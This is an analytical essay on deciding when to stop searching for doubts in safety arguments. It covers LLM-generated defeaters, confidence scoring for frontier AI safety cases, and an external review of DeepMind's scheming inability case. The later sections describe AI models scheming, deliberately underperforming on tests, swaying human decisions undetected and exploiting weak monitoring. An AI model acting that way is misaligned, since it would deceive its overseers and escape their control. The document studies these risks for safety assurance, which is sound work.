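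This test is easy to pass. Neither reviewer gave any of the 42 cruise control defeaters a 0 for "why", so whenever they disagreed, one had given a 1 and the other a 2, and either score would match one of them. The published figures imply that both reviewers gave a 1 to only two of the 42. A program that always answered 2 would therefore match at least one reviewer on the other 40. The actual program nearly did that, giving a 2 to 40 defeaters and a 1 to the other two.

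Rohlinger and colleagues also report that the program agreed with the reviewers more than the reviewers agreed with each other. That was almost guaranteed, because the test consisted mainly of disputed defeaters. The program's kappa with each reviewer was 0.34 for the "what" scores on cruise control. For its other "what" and "why" scores, kappa was between −0.09 and 0.10, which is close to chance.

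They acknowledge that their samples were small and that the program can miss risks that only someone who knows the system would recognise. A larger sample would help, but even scores that matched the reviewers' perfectly would mainly measure how well a defeater was written. About half of the defeaters were specific in every part, but the developers confirmed only a quarter.

### When the supply does not run out

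Suppose a team has 40 hours to judge defeaters and needs ten minutes for each, so it can judge 240. In that time a model could easily write 2,000. If a quarter of them were sound, as in the study, 500 would be, and the team would reach about 60 of those if it read the list in random order. It would stop because it had run out of time, whatever state the argument was in.

The choice of which 240 to read therefore matters a great deal. Automatic scoring could help, but the program in the follow-up gave the top mark in 92% of its "what" and "why" scores on the test set, so it would filter out very few. *LLMs as Judges* (2025), a paper on automating the review of assurance cases, describes such review as still mostly manual. If a language model also did the judging, the team could get through all 2,000, but a similar model would then be both raising and dismissing the doubts, possibly with the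 same blind spots.

Viger argues that a model's mistakes are fairly harmless in this task, because an invented defeater creates false doubt rather than false confidence. That is right for each defeater on its own, but investigating invented doubts leaves less time for real ones. A customer who hears that the team generated 2,000 defeaters may also trust the case more than she should.

A team might instead stop when new prompts only repeat old defeaters, but how soon that happens depends partly on how random the model's answers are. Suppose the drone's pilot gives a model her argument about the battery, and it suggests cold weather, a headwind and an uncalibrated monitor. If the model always gives the same answer to the same prompt, she will see nothing new when she asks again and can stop after two attempts. Khakzad Shahandashti chose GPT-4 Turbo partly because it can produce such deterministic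 output. If the pilot makes the model's answers more random, she may get gusts, turbulence and a stronger wind than forecast, and take much longer to reach the point where she can stop.

The drone and the weather are the same in both cases, but the variety of the model's answers differs. That variety also depends on the prompt and on whether the pilot counts a gust and a headwind as one doubt or two. The rule measures this variety, and a model that has stopped producing new doubts may still have missed a serious flaw. For example, if every prompt is about the battery, the model may never produce a doubt about a broken propeller.

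Researchers could test whether repetition is a useful signal by starting with arguments whose serious flaws are already known, because somebody planted them or an accident exposed them. They would run several models many times with different prompts and record every defeater in order. Judges who didn't know which model had written what would then merge the duplicates and mark the sound ones. The researchers could plot the number of different sound defeaters and the share of known flaws found, both against the number of defeaters generated. Repetition would be a fairly good reason to stop if, on many different arguments, the models had found close to 100% of the known flaws when the first curve went flat, and a poor one if they had found only 60%.

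Neither Viger's slides nor the follow-up contains such curves. Rohlinger and colleagues define a measure of novelty, based on how little a defeater resembles earlier ones, but report no scores for it. The closest they come is the overlap between people and model in the user study, which was measured only once. *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments* (2025), a NASA review, sorts existing studies of how well models do this work into three kinds: those that test the model's knowledge of notation, those that check whether it can reproduce what people wrote, and those that compare models or prompts. None of these would show what a model had missed by the time it began to repeat itself.

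Part of the missing experiment would be easy, because Viger and his collaborators have published all 171 defeaters and the software that generated them. Anyone could run the software again and count the repeated defeaters. Deciding which new defeaters were sound would take most of the time.

### What a reviewer can learn from a card

A team that stops because it has run out of time can at least show how it used that time. In *Defeater Cards* (June 2026), Gohar and colleagues propose a standard form for recording each defeater. They drew 16 criteria from 46 papers and their own experience, and arranged the form under the questions what, why, who, when, where and how.

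The first case study is a drone that flies beyond its pilot's sight and must detect other aircraft. The drone's safety argument assumes that combining several sensors makes detection more reliable. The table shows shortened entries for the fields that matter most when deciding whether to stop.

| A reviewer's question | Fields | Entry for the drone |
|---|---|---|
| How did the team find this doubt? | Source | Analysis of simulated flights, then data from real flights in Arizona |
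| Who looked at it? | Human, automated | Experts in safety assurance, machine perception and regulation; no automated tools |
| Why did they take it seriously or dismiss it? | Rationale, assumptions, severity | Combining badly calibrated sensors can make errors worse; two of eight test flights had late evasive manoeuvres |
| When should someone look again? | Event or trigger, monitoring | Glare near the horizon, or partial cloud |
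| What remains unsolved? | Limitations, residual risks | The fix does not suit every drone, and some aircraft may still go undetected |

The card is useful because a sceptical reader can check the proposed fix against the problem without having been at any of the team's meetings. The description of the problem mentions partly blocked views and radar clutter. The fix keeps the camera from pointing too close to the sun, which should reduce glare but would do nothing about radar clutter.

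The second case study is a circuit made of DNA strands that has to register the order in which chemical signals arrive. Its safety argument relied on reaction rates from idealised conditions. In the laboratory, the timing drifted when the signals were more than 20 minutes apart. The card marks the problem as mitigated after changes to the strands and concentrations, and includes a warning that the fix doesn't cover long storage. Anyone who later wants to store the circuit for months will know to reassess the problem.

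The two examples show that the form can work for very different systems and that filling it in can reveal unrecorded assumptions. They are weaker evidence that other people would use it well, because the researchers wrote the cards themselves and left user studies to future work. The first defeater is still open and the second is mitigated, so neither example shows how a team would justify dismissing a defeater, which is what an outsider most needs to check when reviewing a decision to stop.

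Suppose a team kept 43 of 171 machine-written defeaters and dismissed the other 128. If it handed over only the 43, a reviewer couldn't tell how carefully it had considered the rest. If it also recorded a reason for each dismissal, she could check 20 of them at random. If she disagreed with five, the team should review all the dismissals again. If she agreed with all 20, up to 15% of the dismissals, or about 19, could still be wrong by the rule of three.

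If every card names the same language model as its source and nobody looked at incident reports, a lack of new doubts is weak evidence that the search was complete. A reviewer a year later can check which triggers have occurred and ask about any doubts that nobody reopened in response.

At 15 minutes each, full cards for the 128 dismissed defeaters would take 32 hours, so a team would probably do better to give most of them one line with the source, the reason and the trigger. *Defeater Cards* acknowledges this trade-off between completeness and feasibility, and also that a team using the cards could still game an audit by leaving out awkward defeaters or recording mostly minor ones. Its suggested remedies include outside assessors and formal completeness criteria, though Gohar and colleagues do not yet offer such criteria. When a language model has proposed the defeaters, the team can make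 gaming harder by saving every prompt and answer, so that a reviewer can compare the cards with the model's full output and see which defeaters were left out.

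## Two frontier AI safety cases: stopping under limited time

Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, has no equivalent of aviation's list of software objectives, so each developer has to decide how much assurance is enough. Steve Barrett and five colleagues looked for ways to make that decision in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (February 2025). A year later, Barrett led a team that reviewed a real safety case from Google DeepMind and had to end its search after three months.

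### Seven days to take a model offline

The 2025 team worked with a published template for an inability argument, which is an argument that a model is safe because it lacks the ability to cause a particular harm. The top claim is "Deploying the AI system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". One branch is the claim that the model would not help people carry out known kinds of cyberattack. Nobody can test a model on kinds of attack that don't exist yet, so the other branch relies on noticing new ones quickly.

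Barrett's team expanded part of this second branch with invented details. In their example, the developer detects any new kind of attack within one day, updates the safety case within five more days, and takes the model offline within one day after that. The team added a side-claim that these activities follow each other without delay. If all of this is true, the model stays online for at most seven days after a new kind of attack appears.

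The team gives two defeaters. Attackers have kept new methods hidden for many weeks, so one day may be far too short for detection. And executives may ignore the shutdown procedure when taking the model offline would be costly, even if staff have tested the procedure successfully.

### Three rounds of challengers

Barrett's team expects developers to argue for their own systems as a defence lawyer argues for a client. The remedy is to appoint people to argue the other side, in three rounds.

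1. The people writing the case attack it themselves in regular sessions. They can use a language model, a checklist, or a pre-mortem, in which they imagine that the case has failed and ask why.
2. Experts from elsewhere in the company, who did not help to build the case, look for more defeaters.
3. Outsiders do the same. They might come from a government agency or an organisation that tests AI models, or be independent researchers.

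The developer revises the case after each round. The team hopes that the biases on the two sides will cancel out, or at least correct each other, and cites as evidence an outside review of a missile defence system that uncovered a risk of accidental launch. The example is encouraging, but a courtroom has a judge and disclosure rules, whereas a developer usually decides what its challengers can see and when they must finish. The method also doesn't specify how many challengers each round needs or how long they should look.

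The checklist for the first round has 19 questions: four about faulty reasoning, six about the future, three about completeness and six about cognitive biases. Some are specific enough to expose a flaw, such as the question of whether key terms keep the same meaning throughout. For example, "uplift" might mean more in a claim near the top than in the claims that support it.

Other questions are too easy to satisfy. One is whether the developer has acknowledged that some risks are inherently unpredictable, which a single sentence would satisfy. Another is whether the developer has looked beyond the risks that come to mind first. The example answer is to include at least one threat absent from the literature, but a developer could do that and still miss others.

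### Which doubt to investigate first

A developer with more doubts than time has to put them in order. Barrett's team would start with defeaters that challenge the logic of the argument. Next come those that would force the widest changes to the argument or the system, since such changes can make earlier investigations worthless. Each remaining defeater gets a score:

score = (probability that it is upheld + impact on confidence) / effort

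The impact is how much confidence in the claim would rise if the developer refuted the defeater. The developer can weight each of the three quantities, but in the team's example all the weights are one, and the other inputs are invented too.

| | Attacks stay hidden | Executives keep the model online |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of being upheld | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Impact on confidence | 0.08 | 0.03 |
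| Effort to investigate | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Score | 1.38 | 0.85 |

The developer should therefore look into hidden attacks first. But impact hardly affects the result, because the formula adds it to a much larger number. Without impact, the scores would be 1.25 and 0.81. A third defeater with a probability of 0.9, an effort of 0.6 and no effect on confidence would score 1.5 and rank first. Barrett's team notices the difference in size and recommends trying other weights. Multiplying probability by impact would be a simpler fix, since a defeater with no effect on confidence would then score zero.

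The ranking only sets the order in which the developer investigates the defeaters. A low score doesn't justify skipping a defeater, because Assurance 2.0 requires a response to every one. If the developer has time for only one of the two investigations, it can't yet claim that the model is safe to deploy, whichever it chooses. A good order still saves time if the first investigation reveals a fatal flaw. If the model is already in use, it also shortens people's exposure to the danger.

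A developer short of time will be tempted to accept the second defeater as a residual doubt instead of investigating it. Accepting it requires a risk assessment, which is especially difficult for new kinds of attack because nobody can say how much damage an unknown attack would do in the extra days before detection. Barrett's team has no solution to this, but suggests putting more weight on resilience so that the argument depends less on foreseeing each attack.

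### Why 95% is hard to reach

A simpler rule would be to stop when confidence in the top claim reaches a set level, such as 95%. Barrett's team tests how demanding this rule would be for the seven-day claim, which rests on seven components. Three are claims about detecting attacks, updating the case and taking the model offline. Another three are side-claims about the evidence for each of these, and the last is a side-claim that joins the three claims together.

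If the seven components are independent and all must hold, the confidence in the whole is the product of their probabilities. For equal probabilities p, the developer needs p⁷ = 0.95, so p is about 99.3%. Bloomfield and Rushby's method of adding up the doubts gives almost the same answer without assuming independence. Seven doubts of 0.7% add up to 4.9%, which leaves at least 95.1% confidence.

The team's illustrative values for the components are much lower, between 0.6 and 0.9, and their product is 0.17. The doubts about the components add up to 1.5, which is more than one, so by the second method the developer can't count on any confidence.

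A full safety case has many more components. With 100 components at 99.3% each, the product drops to about 50%, and getting back to 95% would require about 99.95% each. Barrett's team doubts that anyone could justify such figures for a claim about what executives will do under pressure. It adds that 95% could be far too low for a system that might cause severe harm, and leaves the choice of a threshold to future research.

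A fixed threshold also penalises thoroughness. Suppose a developer has seven components at 99.3% confidence each, which just passes a 95% threshold. A reviewer then points out an eighth thing that must be true, and the developer establishes it with the same confidence. The product falls to 94.5%, so the case now fails, although it is better than before. A competitor that never thought of the eighth component would still pass. Barrett's team recognises that thorough cases tend to score lower, and notes that Bloomfield and Rushby allow a manual correction for this. But if developers make the correction themselves, they can also use it to raise a failing score to 95%.

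A developer has better ways to raise the figure. It might find two separate arguments for the same claim, either of which would be enough. If the arguments are independent and each has a 90% chance of being right, the chance that at least one is right is 99%. The developer could also put the probability into the claim itself, for example by arguing that the chance of losses above a certain amount is below a certain percentage.

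In the meantime, few people who work on safety cases seem likely to trust an overall score. Barrett's team cites interviews with 19 practitioners, of whom 13 viewed numerical confidence methods negatively and one viewed them positively. The team agrees with Bloomfield and Rushby that the numbers are more useful for comparing versions of an argument than for deciding whether to deploy.

### Fifty answers from one model

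Each defeater's score requires a probability estimate. Barrett's team had no time to recruit human experts, so it asked GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to give estimates as 50 simulated experts, with roles such as economist or futurist. If the estimates were too spread out, the simulated experts received a summary of all the answers and estimated again, for up to five rounds.

Of eight defeaters in the cyber template, seven had results between 62% and 73%. They included doubts as different as whether serious attacks stay secret and whether evaluators under pressure choose biased tasks. The eighth, with a result of 19%, was the possibility that models scheme and get around fine-tuning, which is extra training that developers use to bring out hidden abilities.

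The team valued the method because it was repeatable. Ten runs gave similar answers, with a standard deviation of 4 to 7 percentage points. But 50 copies of one model share the same training data, so they can all agree on a wrong answer. Showing them each other's answers also makes agreement more likely.

The team tested the method on 100 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus whose answers were already known. The simulated experts were better calibrated than the site's human forecasters, meaning that their probabilities more closely matched how often the events happened. This is some reason to take the method seriously, though questions about world events are a weak test of judgement about safety arguments. The method also tended to avoid extreme probabilities, which may be why it gave seven unrelated doubts such similar probabilities.

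The figures are nearly useless for ranking defeaters, because the gap between the highest and lowest of the seven is 11 points, not much more than the variation between runs. They are no better for deciding when to stop, because they describe an unfinished template, and the team expected further work to remove or reduce most of the doubts. Taken at face value and treated as independent, they would give about a 1-in-3,700 chance that none of the eight defeaters would be upheld.

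### Six reviewers and Gemini 2.5 Pro

DeepMind's safety case, which Phuong and colleagues published in May 2025, is also an inability argument. It concerns scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals its developers did not intend. DeepMind argues that to cause severe harm by scheming, a model would need both stealth as good as that of the most skilled humans and basic situational awareness, which includes knowing and using facts about its own deployment. Gemini 2.5 Pro did poorly on five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness, so DeepMind concluded that it could not cause severe harm by scheming.

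*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes how six people reviewed this argument. Each spent about a day a week on it for three months, or roughly four person-months in all. They first studied the method and read the case separately, so that nobody's first impressions would influence the others. Then they examined the case's scope and logic and drew up a model of the system. After that they brainstormed routes to severe harm, weighed the evidence, and built counter-cases.

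The reviewers often had to supply definitions. DeepMind had not defined "severe harm" for this case, so they chose losses above $1 billion, at least 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from one incident. They couldn't tell whether "internal deployment" meant use within DeepMind or across Google, which has about 185,000 employees. It was also unclear whether the argument covered only the model or also the tools, memory and monitoring around it. This matters because a model that can't find out about its surroundings in a test might read about them in its instructions once deployed.

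DeepMind had a small part in the review. Before the project started, it explained what it meant by the top claim, and near the end it had a chance to comment on a draft. The published review does not include any reply from DeepMind to the individual criticisms.

### Twenty defeaters, ten of them new

Two of the reviewers checked the logic of every element in the argument, each taking one branch and then criticising the other's work. Their final list has 20 defeaters. DeepMind had already noted ten of these, including that AI systems work faster than the people who oversee them and that the human results used for comparison were few and noisy.

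The capture-recapture formula does not apply to this overlap, because the reviewers had read DeepMind's own list of doubts and the two searches were therefore not independent. The reviewers recommend that outsiders form their own view before reading the developer's for some other parts of a review, such as identifying the weakest claims. Doing the same for defeaters would make the overlap more informative.

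DeepMind expected its conclusion to hold in the near future despite the ten defeaters it had noted, so the reviewers assume that it had accepted them as residual risks. But it gave no estimate of those risks and no reason for accepting them. On a strict reading of Assurance 2.0, the case was therefore unfinished even before the reviewers added anything.

Some of the reviewers' new findings are more damaging than a count suggests. Nine of the eleven awareness tests check almost the same thing, which is whether the model realises it must change a configuration file to complete its task. The reviewers count about three distinct tests among the eleven. They think only two of the five stealth tests meaningfully support DeepMind's claim.

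The reviewers also challenge DeepMind's claim that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, from which DeepMind concludes that an AI would need exceptional stealth to do so. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, with estimated losses of $2 billion or more in the UK alone. Their other main example, the trading firm Knight Capital, lost more than $460 million in 2012 after a faulty software release. That is less than half of the reviewers' own threshold for severe harm, so the example is weaker than they suggest. But the CrowdStrike update caused severe harm without anyone hiding anything, so DeepMind would have to narrow its claim or describe better controls.

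### Three ways to argue the opposite

The reviewers brainstormed possible counter-cases and developed the three that seemed most promising.

- The tests can't establish that the abilities are missing. A model might deliberately do badly, and a test shows only what it did on one occasion. The reviewers add that no amount of testing from the outside can demonstrate the very low failure rates that other industries require of their most critical systems.
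- Human oversight may be weaker than DeepMind assumes. People get tired of alerts, trust automation too much and can't read everything that an AI produces. In one of DeepMind's own tests, current models swayed human decisions 35% to 56% of the time without detection.
- Testing the product is not enough. A developer also has to control changes to the model, protect the tests from interference, and show that its managers and safety culture can resist commercial pressure.

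The first two challenge specific steps in DeepMind's argument. The third would apply to almost any safety case that relies on testing a model, so it reveals less about this one, but it may be the most important for a regulator.

All three counter-cases are deliberately one-sided, because the reviewers set out to show that the system was not safe to deploy. They also judged the safety case by the standard for a deployment decision, while admitting that it may have been only research. This is a reasonable way to find weaknesses, but it doesn't give a balanced estimate of the danger. The reviewers say that the counter-cases don't show that severe harm will occur.

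### Failure modes without a full table

The reviewers describe four routes to harm in an analysis that looks a little like an FMEA, though they don't make the comparison. A misaligned model could cause harm directly or weaken the defences meant to contain its successors. People could gradually lose control by relying on AI too much, or an employee could accidentally make harm possible, for instance by giving a model too much access.

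Two tables in the appendix on these routes, with 12 rows each, match systems with ways they could fail. One row, for example, lists a logging system that leaves some channels unmonitored. Counting the rows can't show that the analysis is complete, because each system has one short entry and the reviewers give no agreed list of failure modes. They could have gone further by checking each of the 11 components in their own model of the system against the six named conditions on the military list, such as failing to stop or working intermittently, which would take 66 rows.

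Such a table would help whoever does the next review, but it would miss one of the reviewers' main worries, which is that a model could combine file reads, configuration changes and other harmless-looking steps into a harmful sequence while every component works as designed. To find such sequences, the reviewers suggest STPA's control diagrams.

The outside team asks developers to supply a hazard log and an argument that the log is complete. It gives no such argument for its own four routes, and it lists further topics to investigate, including groups of AI agents that pool their access. With only four person-months, the team could hardly be expected to finish the developer's hazard analysis, but the missing argument is a reason not to treat the four routes as exhaustive.

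### Four doubts left over

The review had a budget but no stated rule for when the search was good enough. At the end, the reviewers went back to the doubts they had written down after their first reading and found four significant ones that they might have developed with more time:

- The case considers whether the model can scheme, but not how likely it is to try.
- It treats the ability to scheme as something a model either has or lacks, when a model might have it in part.
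- A model needs no stealth if nobody is monitoring it effectively.
- The argument claims to be about inability but also depends on human oversight, which would make it partly an argument about control.

Publishing this list was good practice because another team can start from it. The list also shows that the reviewers still had doubts when they stopped searching.

Many of the concerns in the final report were already in the team's combined notes from those first readings. This suggests that a few days of independent reading can reveal much of what is wrong with a case. But the review doesn't record when each defeater was found, so we can't tell from it how quickly the returns diminished.

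How soon a reviewer can stop also depends on what the review is for. If a regulator only wants to know whether a case is ready to support a deployment, the reviewer can stop after finding one serious open defeater, whereas showing that a case is good enough takes much longer. The reviewers say that with closer contact they could have rejected the case early and asked for the missing information. They carried on partly to learn how to do such reviews.

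The reviewers spent four person-months on only one round, in which they responded to DeepMind but DeepMind did not answer. They leave open how many rounds a review needs and whether it can go faster. Speed matters because DeepMind limited its conclusion to immediate successors of the model within four months. A three-month review that began on the day of publication would have left one month to use the result. This review appeared in April 2026, almost a year after the safety case.

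### Recording what the decision-maker does not understand

The person who approves a deployment may have even less time than the reviewers. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (August 2026), Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues worry that executives will approve polished documents, some of them written by AI, without understanding them. They propose that each decision-maker write a personal statement claiming that she understands enough to decide and listing what she doesn't understand.

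Each entry in the list records how well she understands the item and whether her decision depends on it. For an executive at a robotics company who is considering an AI coding agent, two entries might look like this.

| Item | How well she grasps it | Does the decision depend on it? | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|
| How a stealth test works internally | Only its role in the argument | No, only the result matters | Records the gap and moves on |
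| Why code review would catch sabotage | Partly | Yes | Learns more, relies on an expert and says why, or does not decide |

This lets her stop asking questions without pretending to know everything. The third column is difficult because she has to judge the importance of something she doesn't understand. An executive who had seen only the results of DeepMind's eleven awareness tests could easily have decided that how the tests worked didn't matter, and missed that nine of them measure nearly the same thing.

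Barrett and colleagues suggest finding entries for the list by going through the claims, evidence, assumptions and simplifications with guide words, as in a HAZOP. They also want the decision-maker to record any unease about the case as a whole, even if she can't yet explain it. She should then look for something the case obscures, asking, for example, whether it leaves out awkward facts or makes sense only because its system boundary is too narrow. If she still feels uneasy after investigating, the unease becomes a defeater; otherwise, she records it as resolved.

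This makes sensible use of a feeling that people often keep to themselves in meetings. It could also delay a deployment until someone resolves the new defeater. But a lack of unease is poor evidence that a case is sound. An executive may feel comfortable because she has only ten minutes to read the case, or because her career depends on the launch.

Barrett and colleagues tried the approach on an imaginary robotics company whose safety argument draws on DeepMind's. They wrote tests of the decision-maker's understanding, such as having her defend the case without help from AI, but no one has taken them yet.
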